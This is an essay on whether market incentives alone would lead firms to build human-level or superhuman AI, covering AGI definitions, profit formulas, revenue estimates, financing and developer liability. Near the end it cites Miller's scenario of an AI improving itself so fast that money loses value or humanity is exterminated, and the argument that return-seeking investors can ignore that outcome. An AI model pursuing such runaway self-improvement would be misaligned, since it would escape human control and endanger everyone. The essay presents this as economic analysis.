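# Commercial incentives to build human-level and superhuman AI, and the law of owning it and answering for it

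## What the question asks and how to answer it

Human-level AI can do most economically valuable mental work about as well as a competent person. Superhuman AI outperforms the best human experts across most mental work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. The leading builders are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models of their time. They have mixed reasons for trying. Whether profit alone would be reason enough is a separate question, partly economic and partly legal.

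The economic question is whether a human-level or superhuman AI system would earn its developer more than it costs. The law matters because a developer can charge for a system only while it can stop others from taking the system, and because a court may make somebody pay for harm the system does.

### What counts as human-level

Most writers on the subject use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, though not all in the same sense. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system would almost by definition be worth a great deal, though its developer might not collect the money. The definition is also stricter than human-level AI, because the system has to outperform people, when matching them might already be profitable, and has to be highly autonomous,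 which a buyer may or may not want. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the wording "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a phrase that mentions neither work nor autonomy.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and speed, taken from a standard psychological theory of human cognition. The score leaves out specialised know-how of economic value, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore reach 100 per cent without the skills of a tax lawyer, and a company that cared only for profit might see little reason to pay for the last few points. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone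 can generate billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

A third approach defines several levels of capability. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rank general systems by how they compare with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Human-level AI is closest to "Competent", but Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that such a scheme yields a structured space rather than one threshold. That suits a question about incentives, because a company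 can stop at whichever level is most profitable.

The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as their benchmark and treat it as equivalent to "Competent", but the two can differ greatly in commercial value. For example, clients pay for shipping contracts that the median shipping lawyer can draft but the median human cannot.

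The gap between definitions is even wider at the top of the scale. Genewein and colleagues reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that beats large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually everything, for example tens of thousands of people working on one problem for ten years. That is far above superhuman AI, which is measured against the best individual experts. Both definitions exclude AlphaFold, which is superhuman only at predicting protein structures. A company might well find customers for a system better than any living chip designer and have no commercial reason to pursue the higher standard.

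Some researchers reject human intelligence as the standard altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to several well-known definitions, including that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, arguing that human cognition is not really general. This objection is weaker against a definition based on paid work, since there are records of what employers pay for. Morris and colleagues raise a different concern about economic definitions, which is that legal or social barriers may keep a system from doing valuable work it is able to do. They therefore count what a system can do, whether or not it is deployed, but an investor also has to consider deployment because revenue comes only from use.

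Money has depended on these wordings. After Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* by the technology blogger Willison (2026). The charter's phrase was too loose for a contract, so the two companies added a requirement that the systems also generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which relays reporting by The Information. Under that definition, asking whether profit would lead a company to build AGI is close to circular. Microsoft (2025) later announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030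 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison takes this to be the end of the clause.

### Profit and nothing else

"Market incentives alone" describes an imaginary company that seeks only profit. It is not a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. No government has ordered the system from it or subsidises the work. It may still sell to the state as an ordinary customer, such as a tax office that buys software at the market price because it saves clerks' time. The thought experiment excludes a defence ministry that funds development in order to have the system before a rival power does. Everything else stays as it is, including taxes, courts and the ordinary law of contract and property.

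The essay Keep the Future Human, which opposes the race to AGI, lists several motives besides corporate profit that have to be left out here: national economic and scientific leadership, the military fear of coming second, and the wish for power as such. Leaving them out does not necessarily make the imaginary profit-only company slower or more cautious than the real ones. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The imaginary company would make that promise only if doing so was profitable.

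Answering yes would mean only that profit is a sufficient incentive to build human-level or superhuman AI. Profit might not be necessary, since a state could build such a system at a loss, and the people now doing the work might have other motives.

### Five tests and a sum

The imaginary company compares the expected profit of the project with zero and with the best other use of its money. In a simplified form:

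expected profit = p × s × V − K − D

V is the total gain, in today's money, to everyone who uses or sells the system if it works. The developer's share of that gain is s, which economists call appropriability. They measure it as revenue or profit, and here it is revenue because the calculation subtracts costs separately. The chance that the project works is p. K is the cost of developing and running the system, and D is what the company expects to pay in damages and insurance.

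The first test is whether V is large, which depends mainly on how much paid mental work the system could do. The second is whether the developer keeps enough of it. Copying affects both. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an older article about machines with human-level minds, says the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions and the millionth copy thousands or less. Cheap copies mean more users and a larger V, but anyone who gets hold of a copy can undercut the developer without having paid for the first machine. Even without theft, Genewein and colleagues expect that much automated mental work will become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers, and sellers of commodities rarely keep much of the value they create.

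Third, K has to be financed years before the revenue arrives, and a project with a good expected profit can still fail to raise the money. Fourth, buyers may prefer a cheaper tool that does one job well, and the general system's strongest competitor may be such a tool from the same company. Finally, other developers can push prices down, finish first or force everyone to spend more, and any of these can eliminate the gain.

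Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can build either a general system or a narrower one. The general system has a 50 per cent chance of working and would be worth $5 trillion in total if it did. It costs $150 billion to build and carries $20 billion in expected damages. The narrower system has a 90 per cent chance of working and would be worth $1 trillion. It costs $30 billion and carries $2 billion in expected damages. The company keeps 10 per cent of the value in either case.

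| What changes | General system, expected profit | Narrower system, expected profit | What the company builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $80bn | $58bn | General |
| The general system is worth half as much | −$45bn | $58bn | Narrower |
| The developer keeps 6% of the general system's value | −$20bn | $58bn | Narrower |
| Investors will put up no more than $100bn | Cannot start | $58bn | Narrower |
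| The narrower system is worth $1.3tn to its users and seller | $80bn | $85bn | Narrower |
| Rivalry raises the general system's cost to $240bn | −$10bn | $58bn | Narrower |
| Expected damages for the general system rise to $50bn | $50bn | $58bn | Narrower |

A single failure is enough to change the decision. In the last row, the general system would still make money, but the company drops it because the narrower one makes more.

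### Whether, how soon, and for whose good

People who argue about AI and profit often treat three claims as one: that companies would build these systems, that they would build them fast, and that doing so would be good for society. The sum above is relevant only to the first claim.

How fast a company moves depends on what it gains or loses by waiting. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate, by extending recent trends, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so a company with no rivals might sensibly wait for a while. A company with rivals risks one of them succeeding first. Economists describe this risk with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate of a rival's success is 20 per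 cent a year, the chance that a rival succeeds within three years is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 49 per cent.

For society, the company's calculation is too narrow in two ways. It counts only the share of the benefits that the company keeps. In the first row of the table, the expected gain to users and developer together is $2.5 trillion, of which the company receives $250 billion. If the project cost $300 billion, the company would refuse it, although the total gain would be many times the cost. The calculation also leaves out externalities, the costs and benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the decision-maker. Suppose the system cost $150 billion as before but caused $3 trillion of expected harm to outsiders, while the company still expected to pay only $20 billion in damages. Its profit would remain $80 billion and it would go ahead, at a net loss to society of $650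 billion. Profit can therefore lead to too little building or too much, so a forecast that companies will build something is not evidence that they should.

### The legal vocabulary

A legal person is a human or an entity, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and sue or be sued. Property is a right to use a thing, to keep others from using it and to sell it. With AI, the thing is mostly a file of model weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can charge for each use. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, gives up most of that control. Ownership therefore affects the sum through s. The *IEEE Spectrum* article says strong security would presumably stop bootleg copies, but it leaves open whether the machines would be property. It mentions that they might instead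 be free minds in debt to their makers, which would make the developer a creditor instead of an owner.

Engineers and lawyers use the word "agent" differently. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and whose authorised acts bind the principal. For example, when a shop manager orders stock, the owner has to pay for it. An AI agent may place the same order, but that does not make it an agent in law, so a court needs some other ground for holding the owner to the contract.

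Liability is the duty to pay for harm. Under negligence, people are liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay even if they took reasonable care. Suppose an AI system gives a hospital the wrong dose for a patient, although its developer tested the system as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect. The developer would owe the patient nothing under negligence but would have to pay under strict liability. D therefore covers more of the harm under strict liability, including harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

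Either rule works only on someone who can pay the damages. If a company with $2 billion in assets and insurance does $30 billion of harm, it is judgment-proof for the other $28 billion, meaning it cannot pay that amount, so the prospect of owing it does not deter the company. The victims or taxpayers bear that loss instead.

### The order of the steps

It makes sense to start with what the developer would earn, because the rest hardly matters if V or s is small. Next come the investors, who have to pay in advance, then the buyers and their cheaper alternatives, and then the rivals. These steps give a prediction about the imaginary company, which is worth checking against what real developers do. Real developers also have other motives, so the check is fair only once those are separated from the commercial one.

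The first legal step is to establish who owns the system and its output, since any claim to the profits rests on that. The second is to establish to whom the law attributes the system's acts. Only then can we work out who pays when it does harm, because a court usually has to connect the harm to a person before it can order anyone to pay. The amount owed goes back into the calculation as D, and until it does, any answer about whether profit would be enough is provisional.

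## Estimating what human-level AI would earn its developer

An estimate of what a human-level system would earn starts with what mental work is worth today and takes away everything the developer will not collect:

developers' yearly revenue = value of the work × share of tasks the system takes over × price of the system relative to the wage × part of the spending that reaches developers

Suppose knowledge workers produce $40 trillion of value a year and human-level AI takes over 30 per cent of their tasks. Those tasks are worth $12 trillion when people do them. If the system does them for 20 per cent of the wage, buyers spend $2.4 trillion and save $9.6 trillion. Cloud companies, resellers and the consultants who install the system take 60 per cent of the spending, which leaves $0.96 trillion for developers. If three developers split that equally, each would get $0.32 trillion.

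Only the $40 trillion figure comes from a published source. The percentages and the number of firms are assumptions, and the estimate depends heavily on them.

| What changes | All developers, per year | Each of three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.96tn | $0.32tn |
| The work is worth $31tn | $0.74tn | $0.25tn |
| The system takes over 10% of tasks | $0.32tn | $0.11tn |
| The system takes over 60% of tasks | $1.92tn | $0.64tn |
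| The price is 5% of the wage | $0.24tn | $0.08tn |
| The price is 50% of the wage | $2.40tn | $0.80tn |
| Developers get 10% of the spending | $0.24tn | $0.08tn |
| Low on all three (10%, 5%, 10%) | $0.02tn | $0.007tn |
| High on all three (60%, 50%, 60%) | $7.20tn | $2.40tn |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 360, although no single input varies by more than a factor of ten. We can already reject the lower one. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, one company would take in $68 billion a year, which is more than three times the lower row's figure for the whole industry but only about a fifth of $0.32 trillion.

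The share of tasks and the price need separate estimates because a system may be able to do a task and still be too expensive to use. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) uses one function for the largest share of labour tasks that a system of a given capability could perform, and another for the cost of replacing one unit of labour. That cost includes monitoring, maintenance and integration as well as software and hardware. A human-level system could by definition do most mental work, so the 30 per cent is an assumption about how much of that work buyers would hand over. Integration costs discourage buyers, and most of the money spent on integration goes to somebody other than the developer.

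### Where the $40 trillion comes from

In its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that the work of knowledge workers represented more than $40 trillion in economic value in 2025, as reported in Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a large number because it was seeking investors.

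Anthropic's $40 trillion figure looks high in a rough check against world income. Global output last year was $118 trillion, according to World Bank data cited by the business newspaper Mint, and the International Labour Organization puts workers' share of world income at about 52 per cent. All the world's workers, including manual workers, therefore earn about $62 trillion. $40 trillion would be nearly two thirds of that, but knowledge workers are a minority of the workforce, even though they earn more than average. Anthropic may be counting employers' profit on the work as well as the pay, in which case $40 trillion overstates the wages that a cheaper machine could save. The $31 trillion in the table is half of world labour income.

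SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI business, claimed a market of $28.5 trillion in its own prospectus five months earlier. AI made up 93 per cent of that, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Fortune (2026) divides the AI portion into $22.7 trillion for enterprise applications, $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure, $760 billion for consumer subscriptions and $600 billion for digital advertising, all excluding China and Russia. If the $22.7 trillion is what businesses would spend on AI applications, it is almost a fifth of world output, which is hard to believe. It makes more sense as the value of work that AI might do, in which case it belongs at the start of the formula, where Anthropic's figure goes.

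### Why an addressable market is not revenue

Both companies were describing a total addressable market, the sales a company could make if it captured all the demand. Companies have measured it more and more generously. Hindustan Times explains that Snowflake, a data company, multiplied its number of potential customers by what each might spend, while Airbnb counted everything people spend on short stays, long stays and experiences. Anthropic counted the value of the work itself, which nobody currently pays to a software company.

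In the example, the two ideas correspond to $40 trillion and $0.96 trillion. Most of the gap is the value of work the system does not take over and savings that buyers keep. If the developer charged the full wage, employers would have no financial reason to switch.

Companies' estimates of their potential markets have a poor record, with some too high and others too low. *SpaceX's galaxy math* (Axios, 2026) gives three examples. Uber's 2019 prospectus put its market at $5.7 trillion, which a Reuters columnist equated with essentially all journeys in 175 countries, including those by bus and train. WeWork, the office-space company, claimed a $1.6 trillion market the same year and later withdrew its filing. Amazon in 1997 mentioned only the $90 billion world book market. Uber reported about $44 billion of revenue for 2024, less than 1 per cent of the market it had described, while Amazon long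 ago outgrew the market it had cited. *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, by capefearadvisors, points out that SpaceX cautioned that its estimates "may prove to be inaccurate".

Anthropic also cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and believes the impact could be greater. Spread evenly over six years, IDC's figure comes to under $4 trillion a year, about a third of the $12 trillion of work that changes hands in the example. The forecast covers the whole economy's gain, and developers would receive part of it.

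### What happens to wages and prices

The formula uses today's wages, but a system that can replace workers would change what they earn. Economists have modelled this for decades.

In his IEEE Spectrum article, the economist Robin Hanson writes that machines substitute for people in the tasks they take over and complement people in the tasks that remain, because doing one part of a job better makes the other parts worth more. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, machinists and designers earned more, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. The complementary effect has usually been stronger. Hanson argues that this could reverse near human level, because a small further improvement would then let machines take over a vast number of jobs at once. In his earlier paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages first rise with computer productivity but can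 eventually fall as fast as computer prices.

His growth forecast is far more speculative. The shifts to farming and to industry each sped up growth at least sixtyfold, so he reasons that another shift might make the world economy double in a week to a month instead of about 15 years. Two past shifts are very thin evidence for the size of a third. His point about who gets the income does not depend on this forecast. If machines did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of land and of businesses that build, maintain or supply machines.

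*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines when wages would fall. It ranks the tasks that make up work by complexity and assumes that automation takes over increasingly complex ones. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. But if the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit and automation reaches it, wages collapse. They can also fall before that point if automation advances faster than investment, leaving too many workers for the remaining tasks and available equipment.

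Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any human task given enough computing power. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), his model implies that wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate the work, and that labour's share of income approaches zero. If $3 of computing can replace an hour of a lawyer's drafting, for example, no lawyer can charge much more than $3 for that hour.

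In these models, competition pulls the lawyer's pay down to the cost of computing, and it also pulls down the price of AI if several companies sell equally good systems. Most of the income then goes to whoever owns the chips and data centres, and the model developer earns well only if it owns them too or has a model that rivals cannot match. The calculation also has to use wages from before automation throughout, because applying the 20 per cent price to a wage that has already fallen to the machine's level counts the fall twice.

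The difficulty of automating physical work may slow all this down. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* discusses the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, often need enormous computing power, while mathematics and logic need relatively little. If essential physical tasks are expensive enough to automate, people could keep doing them for a very long time and labour would keep a share of income. The paper estimates the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second. If replacing one worker took 10¹⁵ operations a second, an assumption made for illustration, all of that capacity could replace 10 million workers at a time, a tiny share of the world's workforce. While capacity is scarce, its owners can charge more for it.

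Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a broader argument about such bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their view, growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Even with free and instant credit analysis, a bank still has to wait for a court to register the mortgage.

A standard production formula shows how much this matters. Suppose tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. If automation makes tasks that accounted for a fraction x of all costs free and unlimited, and the displaced workers do nothing else, output grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x). The $12 trillion of work in the example is about 10 per cent of world output, so the factor is about 1.11 and the gain is about $13 trillion a year. Under those assumptions, the old wage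 bill is a fair approximation of the value created, even for a system that costs nothing to run. Displaced workers who found other productive jobs would add to the gain.

### What interest rates and share prices show

If investors expected explosive growth, it ought to affect what they pay for bonds. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply this reasoning in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They add that people who fear AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save, so that both hopes and fears should push rates up. The standard relation, in a simplified form, is:

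real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth rate) + yearly risk of extinction

If impatience is 1 per cent, aversion is 1 and growth is 2 per cent, the real interest rate is 3 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent would raise it to 11 per cent. If growth stayed at 2 per cent but people saw a 3 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the rate would be 6 per cent. In a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, the same three economists observed that long-term real rates were much too low to reflect an expectation of either rapid growth or extinction, and concluded that markets did not expect such AI soon.

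Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In their simple model, this means that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or thought extinction or a world of plenty less likely. The sample contains few releases, and plenty of other news moves bond prices in any two-week period. The model also treats the economy as one representative saver. If the gains went to a small group of shareholders and everyone else saved more because they feared losing their jobs, interest rates could fall while AI companies became extremely profitable.

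Low interest rates, even taken at face value, are weak evidence of what developers would earn. The $13 trillion gain in the example, spread over ten years, would add about one percentage point to yearly growth. It would raise real rates by about one point under the relation above, which is hard to separate from the other influences on rates. The developers' $0.96 trillion is under 1 per cent of world output. Investors could therefore expect a trillion dollars of AI revenue a year without also expecting explosive growth.

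Share prices bear more directly on the question. Before Anthropic's listing, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company would need a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its valuation of $965 billion. That revenue is somewhat more than the $0.32 trillion per firm in the example. Investors have since paid more for the shares, but Anthropic's margins have also turned out higher than PitchBook estimated, so less revenue would support the same price. Investors therefore seem to expect revenue of roughly this size, though they need not expect human-level AI. A share price is an average over many possible futures, so a confident expectation of $400 billion in revenue can produce about the same price as a one-in-five chance of $2 trillion.

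### How much of the value innovators keep

The most discouraging evidence for the developer comes from the history of other inventions. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus compared productivity growth in American business from 1948 to 2001 with the profits it brought. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations, while consumers got nearly all the rest through lower prices.

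In the example, developers receive 8 per cent of the value of the work their AI takes over, because they get 40 per cent of a price that is 20 per cent of the wage. That 8 per cent is revenue, whereas Nordhaus measured profit. If developers made a profit margin of 25 per cent, they would keep 2 per cent of the $12 trillion, which is close to the historical average he found. That average covers both patented drugs and inventions that anybody could copy.

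AI models have some of the features that make copying easy, and prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen very fast. The research institute Epoch AI, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), found that the price of matching a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. A developer whose price falls ninefold in a year has to sell nine times as much to keep the same revenue. Part of the fall comes from developers' own savings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that one new model cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than its predecessor, through lower prices and better efficiency, and that the company had preserved its margins.

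Open-weight models limit what a developer can charge for older abilities. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, and a model can match a rival on benchmarks but be less reliable at office work. Even so, the value of the project depends on how long the developer's lead lasts. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, revenue of $0.32 trillion a year for ten years is worth $1.97 trillion today. If imitation halves the revenue every year after the first, it is worth $0.53 trillion.

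Rivals can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights, by training their own systems on its answers. Stanford researchers did this in 2023 for less than $600, training Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that similar imitations copied the original's style much better than its knowledge. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had more success with the method in 2025. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples, mostly written by its own reasoning model R1, and they became considerably better at mathematics and programming. Imitation seems to work best when the copying model already has the underlying knowledge, so it mainly helps competitors who are not far behind. The law may give a developer some protection against copying, but every customer receives answers that could be used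 to train a rival model.

### Whether buyers pay for the newest model

The usual reply is that customers want the best model and will pay extra for it, so last year's prices don't matter to a company that stays ahead. Customers' behavior is good evidence for this.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to many competing models. New models gained users quickly and levelled off within weeks. Some took customers from particular rivals, while others mostly attracted new use. Many applications used several models at once, which suggests that buyers do not see the models as interchangeable. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models were about 90 per cent cheaper than comparable closed ones but had less than 30 per cent of the use. If model answers were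 a commodity, open-weight models would have taken nearly the whole market at that discount.

The same study estimated that a 10 per cent price cut raised use by only slightly more than 10 per cent in the short run. At that rate, the extra use does little more than offset the lower price, and developers' total revenue barely changes. The effect may be larger over a longer period, when companies have time to redesign their work around a cheaper system. OpenRouter's users are also unusually ready to switch models, because the service is designed to make switching easy. A hospital that has spent a year approving one model will be slower to switch.

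Anthropic's accounts offer a more direct test, and they show higher margins than sellers of commodities have. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving its customers. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Counting free use of Claude as a cost would reduce that only to about 81 cents. Partner fees and marketing brought it down to 66 cents.

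By September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were paying about $900 for every $100 they had paid a year earlier, even after accounting for those who had cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But that growth reflects a booming market as much as customer loyalty. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

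The margin may not last. Anthropic has written that customer demand exceeds its computing power, and any seller can charge high prices during a shortage. More capacity could lower the price even if the model stayed the best. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from more than 100 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mostly to models that had become less impressive compared with OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that use is lower in summer. If he is right, a developer can earn a premium for having the best model, but only while it stays ahead.

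Costs rose at the same time. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. But the third quarter's expenses included about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, and without that item Anthropic would have made a modest profit.

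OpenAI's experience suggests that a famous product does not guarantee high margins. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft. Anthropic's suppliers are in a strong position too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and offer competing AI products (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). A cloud company that can push customers towards its own model can influence how much of their money reaches the developer. For that reason, the 40 per cent in the example is probably its least certain assumption.

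Above all, staying ahead costs money every year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion, or 36 per cent of its revenue, on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At the same ratio, a developer with $320 billion of revenue would spend about $116 billion a year. K is therefore partly a recurring cost in the calculation for the imaginary company. A company that stopped spending would keep its old model but lose the premium, and within months it could be competing with an open-weight model.

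## Deciding whether investors would pay for it

A developer has to spend most of this money before anyone knows whether the new system will work, so it has to borrow or sell shares. The money pays for training models, serving customers, the data centres for both, and staff. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Its revenue and operating loss imply about $15.7 billion of other costs, such as staff, marketing and fees to the companies that resell Claude.

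Most of the data centres belong to other companies. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google pay for the buildings and chips, then recover the money through contracts that bind the developer for years. Anthropic promised $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, however much computing it uses, according to the Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report on a draft prospectus. Anthropic could not cancel most of its cloud contracts.

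The published total has risen quickly. It was above $600 billion in that October draft, with another $150 billion under consideration. By 10 November it was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of the contracts run until 2045. Sacra puts the amount due before 2031 at about $447.5 billion, an average of $105 billion a year. The average then falls to about $30 billion a year, unless Anthropic signs more contracts.

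OpenAI needs even more outside money relative to its revenue. It had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to capefearadvisors. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion and its operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's. That implies a quarterly loss of about $13.6 billion, or $54 billion a year at the same pace, though the two companies' accounting differs. OpenAI could use more or less cash than it reports as an operating loss, because the loss includes costs paid in shares and leaves out some payments for equipment.

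### The break-even probability

Suppose success would bring one developer $320 billion a year, its share in the earlier example. Computing costs $90 billion a year over the same ten years, whether or not the project succeeds. If there are no other costs, investors break even when

probability of success × $320bn = $90bn

The probability therefore has to be at least 28 per cent. The table shows how this minimum changes under other assumptions, using a discount rate of 10 per cent.

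| What changes | Probability of success needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| Today's products bring in $40bn a year unless the new system replaces them | 18% |
| Revenue from success starts three years late | 47% |
| Today's products bring in $40bn a year, and success is three years late | 30% |
| Other costs take 47% of the revenue from success | 53% |
| All three | 65% |

The $40 billion and the 47 per cent come from Anthropic's accounts. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Non-computing costs took 47 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of the year. At that rate, Anthropic would have about $43 billion of the $81 billion left to pay for computing.

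Today's revenue makes it easier to finance the company, but it does not necessarily justify trying to build human-level AI. If the company could keep earning $40 billion without trying, that money is no reason to try. Only the revenue it would lose if it stopped improving its models counts as a return on that effort. That share may be large, because rivals catch up quickly.

### Paying in stages

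The table assumes that investors commit to ten years of spending at the start, but in practice they can often stop early. Economists call this a real option, because each stage of spending buys the right, but not the obligation, to fund the next.

Suppose the company spends $90 billion a year for three years and then learns whether the system works. If it does, the company earns $230 billion a year after computing costs for the next seven years. If it doesn't, the company stops. The project now needs a 27 per cent chance of success, compared with 47 per cent when the company has to keep paying for all ten years. Contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel remove much of the advantage of being able to stop, unless it can resell the computing power.

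Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, model the decision in continuous time. The developer spends a constant amount C on research until it launches the system at time T. With interest at rate r, the total cost at launch is

I(T) = C × (e^(rT) − 1) / r

At 4 per cent interest, for example, $90 billion a year for ten years accumulates to $1.1 trillion.

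The profit the developer could make by launching immediately jumps up or down at random times and by random amounts. Breakthroughs raise it, as when deep learning revived the field from 2006, and backlashes lower it, as when British investment in AI collapsed after the Lighthill Report of 1973. At every moment the developer can launch, continue developing or give up. Continuing makes sense while the option to launch later is worth more than launching now. Profits can also jump after launch, because a government may restrict or nationalise the system, or a competitor may appear.

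Gries and Naudé conclude that the size and frequency of the jumps determine how long, and how much, a developer should invest. They think the effort may be too slow and expensive for most private firms, which would leave it to governments and a few large corporations. They were right that few companies could afford it. But a developer in their model earns nothing before launch, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell each intermediate AI system. That revenue makes a long project much easier to finance than Gries and Naudé expected.

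### Why investors may ignore the worst outcome

All these calculations assume that money will still be worth having at the end. In 2012 the economist James Miller, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, examined what happens if it may not be. He explains the argument in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* gives three possible outcomes for a company that tries to build AGI:

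- **Unsuccessful:** the company fails and its investors lose money.
- **Riches:** the company succeeds and its investors become enormously wealthy.
- **Foom:** the company succeeds, but the system improves itself so quickly that money soon loses its value. It might end scarcity, create a strange world without money or exterminate humanity.

Miller compares the investor's position to a bet that a huge asteroid will miss the Earth. You should be willing to bet everything you have, because if you lose, nobody will be around to collect. In the same way, an investor who cares only about returns can ignore foom, since no other investment would have done better in that case. The probability that matters to this investor is

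P(riches) / [P(riches) + P(unsuccessful)]

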